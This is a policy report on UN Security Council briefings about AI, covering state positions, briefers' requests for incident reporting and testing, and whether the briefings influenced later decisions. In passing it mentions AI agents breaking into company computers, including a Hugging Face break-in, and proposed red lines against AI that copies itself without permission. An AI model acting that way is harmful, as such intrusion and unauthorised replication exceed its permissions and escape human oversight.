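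The United States and Russia therefore raise similar objections for different reasons. The United States fears that global rules would slow its companies, while Russia does not want outsiders deciding what a state may do. Anyone drafting such rules would have to satisfy both, and promising light rules would help only with the United States.

### Britain: from principles to a plan for the G20

Britain's first statement was mostly hopeful. James Cleverly told the Council in July 2023 that the biggest changes were still to come and that the gains to humanity would surely be immense (*United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*). He wanted AI to be open, responsible, secure and resilient.

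Britain did not always back global commitments on AI. In February 2025 it joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. That September, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Council that "superintelligence is on the horizon", according to the UK government. He offered "resilience" as the only way forward.

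Miliband was much more definite in 2026. He said governments had to make AI companies transparent and prepare better for accidents, and that people would get the full benefits of AI only with regulation. Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and seek a single set of global standards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told the General Assembly the day before that Britain could be an "honest broker", as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reports.

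The plan has since become somewhat clearer. On 30 November Burnham said that people must always retain control over AI systems, according to the UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that his proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These overlap heavily with what the briefers had requested. But the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office told Parliament that it would give full details of its G20 priorities only after the summit in Miami.

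The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia. Its members have no formal veto, but it works by consensus, so the same disagreement can arise there. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Most African, Asian and Latin American states have no seat of their own, although the African Union joined in 2023.

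### France and the lesson of the atom

France has consistently favoured international work on AI. In 2025 its delegate called AI "the major technological revolution of our century" and pointed to the Global Partnership on AI, which France had started with Canada. As convener in 2026, Jean-Noël Barrot said that AI's capabilities must advance only as fast as people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and he wanted a global governance mechanism within the UN.

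Read literally, Barrot's condition would require developers to slow down whenever testing fell behind. This is a realistic possibility, since METR's reviewers found Anthropic's evidence inadequate a month later. Kratsios had come to reject this sort of constraint.

Barrot compared AI with HAL 9000, the runaway computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and with the beginning of the atomic age. He said the international community had to regulate AI, "just as with the atom back then," to get the benefits and avoid the worst.

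Nuclear technology is a less encouraging precedent than Barrot made it sound. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed international control of dangerous nuclear work, with no veto to protect violators from punishment. The Soviet Union objected, and the plan failed in the Security Council. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not open until 1957, and by the time states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, five countries had the bomb. Nuclear material is also easier to track than AI, because inspectors can measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, while anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them. The comparison supports starting early, but it also shows how easily the Council can deadlock over a technology that its permanent members are competing to develop.

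### What the wider membership wanted

尚 and 谭 quote all five permanent members at the French meeting but none of the ten elected members. The Korean open debate of 2025 is a much better guide to other governments' views, because so many spoke that it ran into a third day.

#### Access to AI

African governments talked most about being left out. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that 38% of Africa had internet coverage, compared with a world average above 68%. The continent had 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity for storing and processing data. He also said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for testing AI. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Guyana's foreign minister shared the concern about a widening divide.

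Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, recalled what slavery and gunpowder had done to Africans and asked for a global framework to limit the power of "a few countries and private companies". Panama's foreign minister also wanted an international regulatory framework, with transparency and equal access. Nepal described its shortages of infrastructure and skills and its reliance on foreign platforms.

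These speeches fit what Yejin Choi had told the same meeting about smaller models and shared computing, but they fit licensing less well, because strict licences could keep newcomers out. Kabba's framework could mean either wider access or tighter limits on the leading companies, and a drafter would have to ask him which.

#### Military use

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said the recent conflict between India and Pakistan was the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous munitions and fast cruise missiles against another. He argued that AI makes force easier to use and leaves less time for diplomacy. Brazil raised reports that AI had built lists of targets in Gaza that may have included hundreds of civilians, and Malaysia accused Israel of using Gaza to test AI weapons and surveillance. The Israeli military says its analysts check targets themselves.

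Ukraine uses AI in air defence and is testing it for clearing mines. Its foreign minister accused Russia of using AI to kill and destroy, and he quoted President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's demand for global rules on AI weapons. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that in current wars humans often no longer pull the trigger, because they cannot deal with so many targets quickly enough.

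#### Disinformation

Governments have worried about false information since the first meeting, in July 2023. When members met informally that December, Britain's Mungo Woodifield, in *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*, called it a common concern of the July session. In 2025 the Philippines warned that AI-made propaganda could undermine elections and social order, and Thailand said that cross-border disinformation could inflame conflicts.

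The mismatch between briefers and states therefore runs in both directions. None of the requests the three executives reportedly made in 2026 dealt with AI-assisted targeting or disinformation, and access came up mainly in Clément Delangue's remarks about unequal power. Altman's requests did not address the problems that the ministers from Algeria and Pakistan had raised.

#### Proposals for the Council itself

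A few states outside the Council had specific ideas for it. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, Guatemala suggested red lines for AI that threatens peace, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself, copies itself without permission or helps to create weapons of mass destruction. This went further than Bengio, who had supported red lines that day without saying which authority should set them.

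Singapore wanted the Council to use AI in its own work, hold regular exchanges, and recognise that an AI incident could cause states to misread each other and escalate. Balakrishnan did not rule out the Council coordinating a response to such an incident. Brazil thought policymaking belonged in the General Assembly. Latvia, about to join the Council, promised to keep raising the subject.

### Which requests got an answer

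Kariuki called LeCun's and Li's briefings insightful. In 2024, Fu said in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that he found the experts at the Swiss meeting on science "very inspiring". Neither compliment committed a government to anything, so polite thanks are a poor measure of influence. The table compares the main requests with the closest replies, some of which came before or after the briefing itself.

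| Request | Who asked | Closest support from states | Opposition or silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards and tests | Clark, Altman, Amodei | Britain, through the G20; France, through the UN | The US rejects a new global structure; Russia wants national controls |
| Incident reporting | All four briefers in 2026 | Britain's proposed compact; US and Chinese talks on notification | No known rejection of the idea itself |
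| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Amodei | Guatemala's similar red line in 2025 | No known reply by name |
| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio | Britain's independent safety checks are the nearest equivalent | No known backer; the US would oppose a global licensing body |
| Mandatory sharing of agent traces | Delangue | None known | Silence |
| Jointly trained open model | LeCun | None known | Silence |
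| Wider access and shared computing | Li, Choi | Many developing states and China support the aim | The US offers access through partnerships instead |
| Human decisions on nuclear weapons | Zeng | Guatemala and Brazil in 2025; US, British and French pledges | No known rejection of the principle |

Miliband endorsed the executives' warning and their call for standards, but he did not adopt anyone's exact proposal. Incident reporting got the most support, probably because it involves sharing information and leaves each government to decide how to respond. Xinhua reports that Bengio also asked for a common definition of an AI incident, which governments would need before they could compare reports.

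States said less about the requests that would impose the greatest burdens. Licences could stop a company from training a model, full traces could expose its secrets, and a jointly trained model would need expensive computers. These proposals may still find support, but a minister faces no consequences for ignoring them at a briefing.

The UN Secretary-General has been more receptive than most states. At the Council's open debate of 24 November 2026, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to verify risks and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the makers of these technologies to account. Bengio had used the same three examples two months earlier. Guterres can promote these ideas but has no vote in the Council.

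### The prospects for a Council text

While these positions hold, the Council is very unlikely to adopt a resolution that sets binding standards for frontier AI or creates a body to enforce them. The United States would have strong reason to veto it, and Russia might veto it even if the United States did not. Either country could also block a presidential statement, which requires the agreement of all fifteen members.

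The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have agreed on general language before. In 2024 China co-sponsored the American resolution on safe AI in the General Assembly, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on building countries' AI capacity. Agreement with Russia on military AI is harder to reach. That December, Russia cast one of only two votes against the Assembly's resolution on the subject.

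A narrow text would have a better chance of adoption. One candidate is a statement that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep human control over such decisions, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. Russia would still have to agree, and it has made no similar pledge.

Keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons looks easier because it builds on resolution 1540 and does not require members to accept any theory about loss of control. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Using AI to check for weapons is different from Amodei's ban, but a statement could mention both. Members would still have to work on the wording, as they reportedly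 did in the Council's September 2026 talks on terrorism.

Pressure for something broader is growing outside the Council. Two days before the French meeting, Norway and Finland began an initiative for international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. None of these five countries had a seat on the Council or could overcome a veto. A change in US policy would matter more, and the US position has already reversed between December 2024 and September 2025, after a single election.

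## What changed after the briefings

By early December 2026, more than three years after its first meeting on AI, the Security Council had not adopted a resolution or presidential statement with AI as its subject. Governments had done more elsewhere. The General Assembly had created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, states in Geneva had agreed to start work on rules for autonomous weapons, and the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. All of this came after at least one Council briefing, but most of it was already under way when the briefers spoke.

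### What the Council itself adopted

In March 2026, Security Council Report found that the Council had adopted only one text on technology as a subject in its own right. This is the presidential statement of October 2024, the only one listed in Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies*. The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024) covers science in general and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The members came closest to AI when they recognised that converging scientific fields may bring "an unprecedented acceleration in capabilities and breakthroughs in the current decade". They promised to consider such advances more systematically, but only "where appropriate" and within the Council's mandate.

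Earlier drafts would have given outside experts a firmer role. According to Security Council Report, members cut references to expert advice and to partnerships with scientists who could supply the Council with evidence. Members also cut a reference to anticipating the effects of science, although Switzerland had put "anticipating" in the meeting's title.

Cybersecurity has fared no better, even though the Council has discussed it more often. After chairing the first open debate on the subject in June 2021, Estonia sounded out the other members on a draft presidential statement. It gave up on the statement because members disagreed about how international law applies online, and some feared getting ahead of talks in the General Assembly.

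Security Council Report has also collected passages about technology from Council texts on other subjects. Its list quotes fourteen resolutions adopted between 2001 and 2025, and none of the quoted passages mentions AI. A 2024 resolution on terrorist sanctions comes closest, referring to the internet and "other new and emerging technologies". The list is preliminary, so another resolution may mention AI in passing. The Council can write a technology into a mandate when a mission needs it. In 2013, it told peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to use surveillance drones to help monitor an arms embargo.

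It is less clear whether the Council named AI in its statement on terrorism of 11 September 2026. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) describes passages on new technologies, the internet and drones, but none on AI. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*, a report from the Indian agency IANS, quotes a sentence that lists AI with drones, satellites and social media, but attributes it to a press statement. That is a different and weaker kind of text, so the quotation may come from another document. Even if the Council adopted the sentence, it mentioned AI only as one of several tools that terrorists use.

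The Council had already unanimously adopted a presidential statement on terrorism in January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement* (2025). A UN News report carried by Global Issues was therefore wrong to call this one the Council's first in five years.

The joint statement on AI of 31 December 2025 committed only Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece. According to the Stimson Center, they urged other states to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". This wording restored a verb that the full Council had cut a year earlier.

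Three years may be too short to expect a resolution. The Council first took up small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted its first resolution on them fourteen years later. But it agreed on six presidential statements about small arms in the first eight years, and it has yet to agree on one about AI.

### A test for influence

A briefing influenced a later decision if the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can rerun events to find out, but three questions help:

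1. Did the change come after the briefing?
2. Do documents or participants cite the briefing?
3. Was the change already under way?

Answering the first question can only rule out influence. A citation is better evidence, though a minister may quote an expert to support a plan the government already had. If the change was already under way, the briefing may still have sped it up or altered its wording.

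The same government can also be behind both a Council meeting and a related resolution. The Republic of Korea convened the 2025 debate on AI and had earlier helped draft the General Assembly's resolution on military AI. Its interest in the subject explains both, so one may not have caused the other.

The October 2024 statement shows why the exact order of events matters. Four experts briefed the Council and urged it to keep up with quantum technology and artificial general intelligence, and the Council adopted the statement after the debate (United Nations, 2024). But Security Council Report (2024) wrote before the meeting that the Swiss draft was under silence procedure until Monday morning, the day of the briefing, meaning it would count as agreed unless a member objected by then. The experts therefore had almost no chance to change the statement.

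The table applies the first and third questions to the main candidates.

| Change | Timing | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes for testing AI, November 2023 | Four months after the first briefing | Britain had set up a task force on frontier models |
| Assembly resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Eight months after the first briefing | American work on principles for AI at home |
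| Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | Five days after the second briefing | A committee had approved the draft in November |
| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | After two briefings | UN plans for an advisory body on AI, dating from 2020 |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Around the time of the fourth briefing | Official talks on AI since May 2024 |
| Council expert group on technology, November 2026 | After all four briefings | A published proposal from March 2026 |
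| Work on rules for autonomous weapons, November 2026 | After all four briefings | Talks in Geneva since 2014 |
| Britain's plan for the G20 | Britain announced it during the week of the fourth briefing | The prime minister had raised it the day before |

Published accounts of these changes credit a briefer in only one case, the British plan.

### From an atomic agency to an advisory panel

Proposals for an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency predate the Council's first meeting on AI. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need such an agency for superintelligence. On 12 June António Guterres told reporters that he favoured the idea and was planning an advisory body on AI. He had first proposed such a body in 2020.

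Five weeks later, according to the United Nations, he told the Council that he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to help govern AI. He named the atomic agency, the UN's civil aviation agency and its panel on climate change as possible models.

At that meeting, Jack Clark of Anthropic called for better tests. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said the UN must play a central role in setting up a framework for AI, and proposed a working group within the Council. Neither outside briefer is recorded as asking for an agency. The proposal that later shaped UN institutions came from the Secretary-General, who had made it publicly before the briefing.

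In its final report, in September 2024, the High-level Advisory Body considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but did not recommend one yet. It thought states might need one if the risks became more serious. That same month, the General Assembly accepted the body's milder proposals, for the panel and the dialogue, in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. The Assembly settled the terms of both in August 2025.

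The result is closest to the climate panel, one of Guterres's three models. States kept the parts of the idea that limited their sovereignty the least, and neither new body can send inspectors into a laboratory.

Zeng is the closest thing to a link between the first briefing and this outcome. He joined the advisory body three months after he spoke, and could have repeated there what he had told the Council. But he had already helped draft UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, so he was an obvious candidate even without the briefing.

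Dates are especially misleading in September 2025. The Korean debate took place on the 24th and the Assembly launched the Global Dialogue on the 25th, but the Assembly had decided on the Dialogue a month earlier. The meetings fell together because national leaders were in New York that week. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, treats the two meetings as parts of one UN effort, but notes that the Assembly's meeting did not deal with military AI, the main subject in the Council the day before.

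### Tests and resolutions

Governments came closest to meeting Clark's request, which was for tests of AI models. Britain and the United States both announced institutes to test frontier models in November 2023, and Britain's grew out of a task force it had announced in April with £100 million of public money. In June, a month before Clark spoke, the British prime minister had said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give the government early access to their models. Clark was therefore asking the Council to support something his company was already arranging with the government that had invited him. His speech may have helped spread the idea to other governments, but no published evidence shows that it did.

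The General Assembly's first two resolutions on AI were closer to what their sponsors had told the Council than to what the briefers had said. In July 2023 the American delegate spoke of making AI systems safe and trustworthy, and the United States led a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI the following March. China's ambassador asked for equal access for developing countries, and China led a resolution on building their AI capacity in July 2024. Both governments held these as settled positions and were also promoting them elsewhere. The drafters of the American resolution deliberately excluded military AI, the field where the Council has the most authority.

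The text of the General Assembly's resolution on military AI was finished before Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li briefed the Council on 19 December 2024. The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the draft in early November, although the full Assembly did not adopt it until 24 December.

Another resolution, from December 2025, led to the first UN meeting devoted to military AI, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026) reports that the organisers asked participants to reflect on the Secretary-General's 2025 report on the subject and to consider what the Assembly might do that autumn. The United States did not attend. The organisers started from a report the Assembly had requested, so the Korean debate could at most have added some momentum.

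### Autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years to draft a text and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, so the UN News report carried by Global Issues describes the conference as a push that fell short.

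States had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2023 they instructed their expert group to report to the 2026 conference, which made it the natural place for a decision regardless of what happened in the Security Council. The countries that wanted a treaty had also been building their majority in the General Assembly.

Guterres is the clearest link between the two processes. In July 2023 he told the Council that states should conclude a binding treaty on such weapons by 2026, a deadline governments missed. On 24 November 2026, three days after the Geneva decision, he was still asking the Council for negotiations to begin urgently, Xinhua reports.

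### The channel between the United States and China

The US-China channel for AI incidents looks at first like the strongest evidence that the briefings had influence. All four briefers asked for some form of incident reporting on 23 September 2026, the day before Xi Jinping was due at the White House. After the summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

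The timing makes this reading less likely, because governments rarely draft an agreement of this kind in a day or two. American and Chinese officials had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The summer's break-ins had also given both governments a reason to want a warning system, and they could learn about the break-ins without a Council briefing.

Altman may have influenced the agreement in ways other than his speech to the Council. He was expected at the dinner for Xi, and OpenAI has many ways to reach the White House. Evidence that he shaped the channel would therefore not show that the speech had any effect.

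The channel is also narrower than what Altman requested. According to Xinhua, he wanted governments to share information about emerging threats with technical experts and critical infrastructure operators. The Center on International Cooperation calls the result a narrow deal between two states and contrasts it with the UN's processes, which are open to all. The deal suited an American administration that had just told the Council it would not accept global governance of AI.

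Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control". China had told the Council much the same in 2023, so that wording need not reflect anything a briefer said.

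### The two most promising cases

On 18 November 2026, Council members held the first meeting of an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, according to Global Issues. The group has the same purpose as the Council working group Zeng proposed, but it covers all technology and has less standing than the formal body he seems to have had in mind.

The group matches a later proposal much better. In March 2026, Security Council Report recommended an informal expert group with the same name. It argued that interested members could start one without a resolution or everyone's consent, as Britain did for the protection of civilians in 2009 and Germany and others did for climate in 2020. That proposal included a practical plan for setting up the group, while Zeng's speech contained only a sentence about it. Still, the briefings may have helped persuade members that a group was worth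 having. No comparable group existed beforehand, so this is one of the few changes that do not fail the third question outright.

The only clear citation came from Britain, when Ed Miliband endorsed the company heads' warning as he set out the G20 plan. But the prime minister had made his "honest broker" offer the day before, so the warning supported a policy Britain had already chosen.

The briefers may still influence the details of Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact". If the final text adopts, for example, Yoshua Bengio's idea of a common definition of an AI incident, and British officials say where they got it, there would be much stronger evidence of influence for the September meeting than for any earlier one.

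### What changed for the companies

Only the 2026 briefing contained company promises that anyone can follow up, and ten weeks is a short time in which to judge them.

Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic tests its models and publishes its risk reports described existing practice. Anthropic did change its practice in October, after the briefing, when it gave METR, an outside evaluator, wider access to its internal systems. However, Amodei had already called for continuous access for independent evaluators in his essay of 12 September, eleven days before he spoke in New York, so the change more likely originated with the essay than with the briefing.

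No one can yet judge whether Amodei and Altman have kept their promises to slow down, because neither gave a threshold for stopping. OpenAI's pause in training would be evidence that Altman kept his promise only if the company showed that the pause began or continued because of what he told the Council.

There is no public sign that a regulator has relied on something an executive told the Council. Regulators in some places had little use for the executives' speeches because they already had a legal right to companies' incident reports. The European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and California's legislature passed a law with a similar duty that September. Both came a year before the executives asked the Council for incident reporting.

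The speeches could later be used as evidence in disputes over what a company knew. An executive who has told the Security Council that people could lose control of AI would find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen an accident. Investors might also compare the speeches with what Anthropic and OpenAI disclose when they sell shares. Nobody seems to have used the speeches in either way yet.

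### Vocabulary, attention and a public record

Defenders of the briefings usually claim smaller effects. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* argues that Council debates are already shaping norms. By repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control", states make some positions harder to defend and may gradually create customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states without a treaty.

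Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and it was already familiar when Brazil's ambassador recalled it in the Council in July 2023. The Council may still have spread it, since people take a phrase more seriously when ministers use it in the chamber.

The legal part of the argument is weaker. Customary law requires a general practice that states follow because they believe the law obliges them to. Governments' speeches count as evidence of that belief, but they do little if the states that build autonomous weapons act otherwise. Companies and professors are not states, so what they say as briefers does not count, and they can contribute only by persuading governments to adopt their language.

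There is some sign that the briefings spread a shared vocabulary. The common baselines for frontier AI that Guterres asked for in November 2026 resemble what Altman and Amodei had requested two months earlier. He advised states to pursue them through the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which he described as giving every country the same evidence and a voice. He could have taken the wording from the Panel, his own staff or many other sources, so this effect is believable but very hard to trace to any one briefing.

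The number of speeches mentioning AI in the General Assembly's general debate rose from 5 to 128 in four years, and the Security Council held all four of its AI meetings during that period.

Nearly everything else that has made governments notice AI also happened after the earlier count, which dates from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have started using such systems, armies have used AI to select targets, several governments have held summits on AI, and AI agents have broken into companies' computers. The fourth Council meeting can explain very little of the total, because it took place during the same week as the speeches. Attention clearly grew, but it might have grown about as much if the Council had never discussed AI.

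A better study would use yearly counts to test whether mentions jumped after July 2023, and whether states that had sat on the Council raised AI sooner than similar states that had not. Even a clear difference could have another explanation: governments that seek a Council seat may follow new security issues more closely anyway.

The easiest effect of the briefings to demonstrate is the public record they left. Anyone can compare the position the United States took in December 2024, when it convened a meeting on AI, with its rejection of international control nine months later. Anthropic's critics can quote Clark's 2023 warning about leaving AI to private companies.

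### Do briefings take the place of action?

Critics can reply that a record of warnings is of little use if nobody acts on them. In July 2023 a minister from the United Arab Emirates urged states to agree on rules for AI "before it is too late", and Mozambique's deputy foreign minister asked for an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor its use. Three years later, states still had no such global agreement, and the next set of speakers asked for something similar. The Center on International Cooperation also lists the lack of structured access to technical expertise as the first of five gaps in the Council's ability to deal with AI, and inviting famous experts once a year has not closed that gap.

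A stronger form of the objection is that briefings delay action. A government can point to a well-publicised meeting as proof that it takes AI seriously, and a company can do the same with its chief executive's appearance. Public pressure may then ease even though nothing has changed.

No government is known to have dropped or postponed a proposal because the Council had held a briefing, which is the evidence needed to show that briefings took the place of rules. Estonia abandoned a text after a debate in 2021, but because members disagreed about its content. Given the American and Russian positions, a binding resolution on frontier AI was not possible in 2025 or 2026, so cancelling the briefings would probably have ended the Council's discussion of the subject without leading to rules. The General Assembly created its new bodies during the same years in which the Council was only holding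 discussions.

The objection therefore describes the Council's output fairly, but its claim about cause is unproven. The new expert group may provide better evidence. Security Council Report modelled its proposal for the group on the one for the protection of civilians, which meets mainly before the Council renews the mandates of peacekeeping missions. If members use the new group in the same way, references to AI should start to appear in resolutions on particular missions, as references to climate did from 2017.

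## Proposals for better briefings

Most proposals for improving how the Council learns about AI require as little agreement among its members as possible. The Council has gone three years without a text on AI, so this is a sensible place to start. But arrangements that need no agreement also give nobody the right to see a company's records.

### Five gaps

In *Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation at New York University identifies five gaps in the Council's ability to deal with AI:

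1. The Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on the risks.
2. Members don't consistently consider AI when they deal with particular countries.
3. Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI is involved.
4. Members have not worked out when AI would amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
5. The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as monitoring sanctions.

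The paper argues that the Council's design doesn't suit the conflicts it now faces, in which private companies matter and outsiders often can't see how an algorithm works. It also notes that the Council has no systematic way to use the expert bodies that the General Assembly has created. This reasoning can show that a tool is missing, but the Council's experience in other fields is a better guide to whether the tool would change anything.

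The first gap is the lack of structured access to expertise. The Council has heard from nine outside experts on AI, but members have no regular way to ask a briefer follow-up questions, request the records behind a claim, or check six months later what became of a promise.

The paper is mainly about AI in conflict, and its list omits two weaknesses of the briefings themselves. Speakers need not disclose their interests, and nobody is assigned to answer their claims. The table therefore adds three ideas to the six that respond to the gaps. The entries on resistance and cost are rough judgements.

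| Proposal | Failure it addresses | What it needs | Likely resistance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring AI briefings | Attention depends on who is president | A willing president each time; a resolution or agreed statement for a fixed cycle | Russia, and the US if talk turns to global rules | Low |
| Regular appearances by the Scientific Panel | Members may take one expert's view for the science | An invitation, with nine votes if a member objects | The US, and states that want the Panel to serve only the Assembly | Low |
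| AI analysis in country files | Members discuss AI only in general | The Secretariat's initiative; a resolution to put it in a mandate | Host governments, Russia, China | Analysts' time |
| Technical experts on sanctions panels | Nobody traces the technology to a violator | Agreement in the sanctions committee; a resolution to enlarge a panel | States under investigation and their allies | One specialist per panel |
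| Informal expert group | Diplomats have nowhere to ask detailed questions | A few interested members | Members who stay away | Diplomats' time |
| Guidance on Article 39 | Members share no idea of when AI threatens peace | Consensus for a statement, or a resolution | Probably all five permanent members | Almost none |
| Disclosure of interests | Members can't discount self-interested advice | The president's request; consensus for a standing rule | Some speakers and the states that invite them | Almost none |
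| Paired company and independent speakers | Claims go unanswered | The president's choice of guests | Companies that fear a public rebuttal | Low, unless the evaluator needs paying |
| Closed technical sessions | Public speeches omit sensitive detail | An invitation from any member | Companies' lawyers, and states left outside | Low |

### Making the briefings regular

In October 2024 Mozambique asked for regular briefings and reports on scientific advances, and a year later Slovenia asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI, according to Security Council Report. The Stimson Center considered Slovenia's proposal a practical way forward, partly because states had raised so many different concerns in the 2025 debate that the Council needed to narrow its focus.

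A schedule alone would add little, because the Council has already met on AI about once a year and each president has chosen a new theme. Nothing obliges later presidents to continue France's work, although Barrot wrote in his October article that the French meeting had begun an effort at regulation that would take time but was irreversible.

Security Council Report proposes that interested members make voluntary commitments and carry them from one presidency to the next. The proposal follows the example of Ireland, Kenya and Mexico, which held the presidency in consecutive months in 2021 and promised to prioritize women, peace and security, the Council's name for its work on women in conflict. More than 20 current and former members have since endorsed such commitments. But members did little to follow through on some of the promises, and their efforts to maintain continuity between presidencies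 have often consisted of strategy meetings and joint press appearances.

A version for technology would include an annual open debate and a short handover note at the end of each presidency. The note would be more useful than the debate because it could record what briefers promised and which questions they left unanswered. No permanent member could veto the arrangement, but it would last only as long as its supporters stayed on the Council. Of the four governments behind the joint statement of December 2025, Slovenia left the Council on the day of the statement, and Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026, so only France will remain.

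The Scientific Panel could provide some of the missing continuity because its members remain when the presidency changes, but its timing would have to improve. *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in as leaders were gathering in New York. By then, most governments had probably written their speeches.

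Separating the Panel's findings from its co-chair's opinions would also help. A Council president could ask another Panel member to present what all 40 members had accepted, and separately invite co-chair Yoshua Bengio to argue for licences. Because the Panel is not allowed to study military AI, meetings on targeting or autonomous weapons would need a different briefer, perhaps from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

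More science will not necessarily produce more agreement. The Global (2024), a study of cybersecurity at the Council based on documents and interviews with experts, found that technical expertise can help members narrow a topic until they find something they agree on. It also warned that expertise can carry a political agenda. Opponents may also use a subject's technical nature as a reason to send it elsewhere. When the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024, China called the issue "highly specialized and technical" and suggested that other forums would suit it better.

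### AI in country files and sanctions work

The Council does its most consequential work on particular countries, where it renews missions, imposes arms embargoes and receives reports every few months. If AI were included in that work, a report on a civil war could cover AI-assisted targeting or faked videos alongside troop movements.

Members who resist a general debate may behave differently when discussing a specific case. In September 2024 Lebanon accused Israel of a large-scale cyberattack after thousands of pagers exploded, and Algeria asked for a meeting under the Council's existing item on the Middle East. Russia, which opposes regular Council meetings on cybersecurity, used this one to urge Lebanon to use a UN directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. The General Assembly's negotiators had created the directory, so Russia was using the Council to promote a tool that all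 states had already accepted.

The Secretary-General does not need a resolution to include AI in his reports. Early drafts of the October 2024 statement encouraged him to reflect scientific advances in reports on countries. Members cut that passage but did not forbid him from doing so. He would need analysts who understand the technology, and the UN is short of money. Some missions, including those in Cyprus and the Central African Republic, are already building AI tools for their own analysis.

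Host governments may object to being studied. In 2021 China argued that peacekeeping missions should consult the host country before using technology for surveillance. That concern is reasonable for drones and intercepted calls, but less so for a paragraph of analysis based on published evidence.

Sanctions panels have shown what specialists can add. These are small teams of experts that investigate violations, such as arms smuggling, for the Council's sanctions committees. In 2021 the panel on Libya reported that drones and other weapons had attacked retreating fighters. These weapons included the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which the panel said could attack without a data link to an operator. The report drew worldwide attention because this may have been the first use of an autonomous weapon against people. It did not establish whether the Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone.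 A panel member who could recover and read the weapon's software might have got closer to an answer.

The panel on North Korea shows how fragile such work can be. It had become one of the main public sources on the country's cyber thefts, and in early 2024 it was investigating 58 suspected attacks worth about $3 billion. That March, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate and the panel closed. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and the Republic of Korea, then set up a monitoring team outside the UN. The new team can investigate, but it represents only governments already critical of North Korea, and its findings carry less authority than the panel's did.

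### What the informal expert groups have achieved

The technology group that first met in November 2026 closely resembles two informal expert groups, one on climate and one on women, peace and security. The Council established the women, peace and security group through a resolution in 2015.

The women's group discusses individual countries, so its members hear information they can use. At a meeting on the Democratic Republic of the Congo in November 2023, participants described online and in-person harassment of women standing for election. They also heard that the UN mission had passed information on specific incidents to the authorities and supported centres that helped detect attacks on women voters and candidates. The Council published a summary as an official document a month later.

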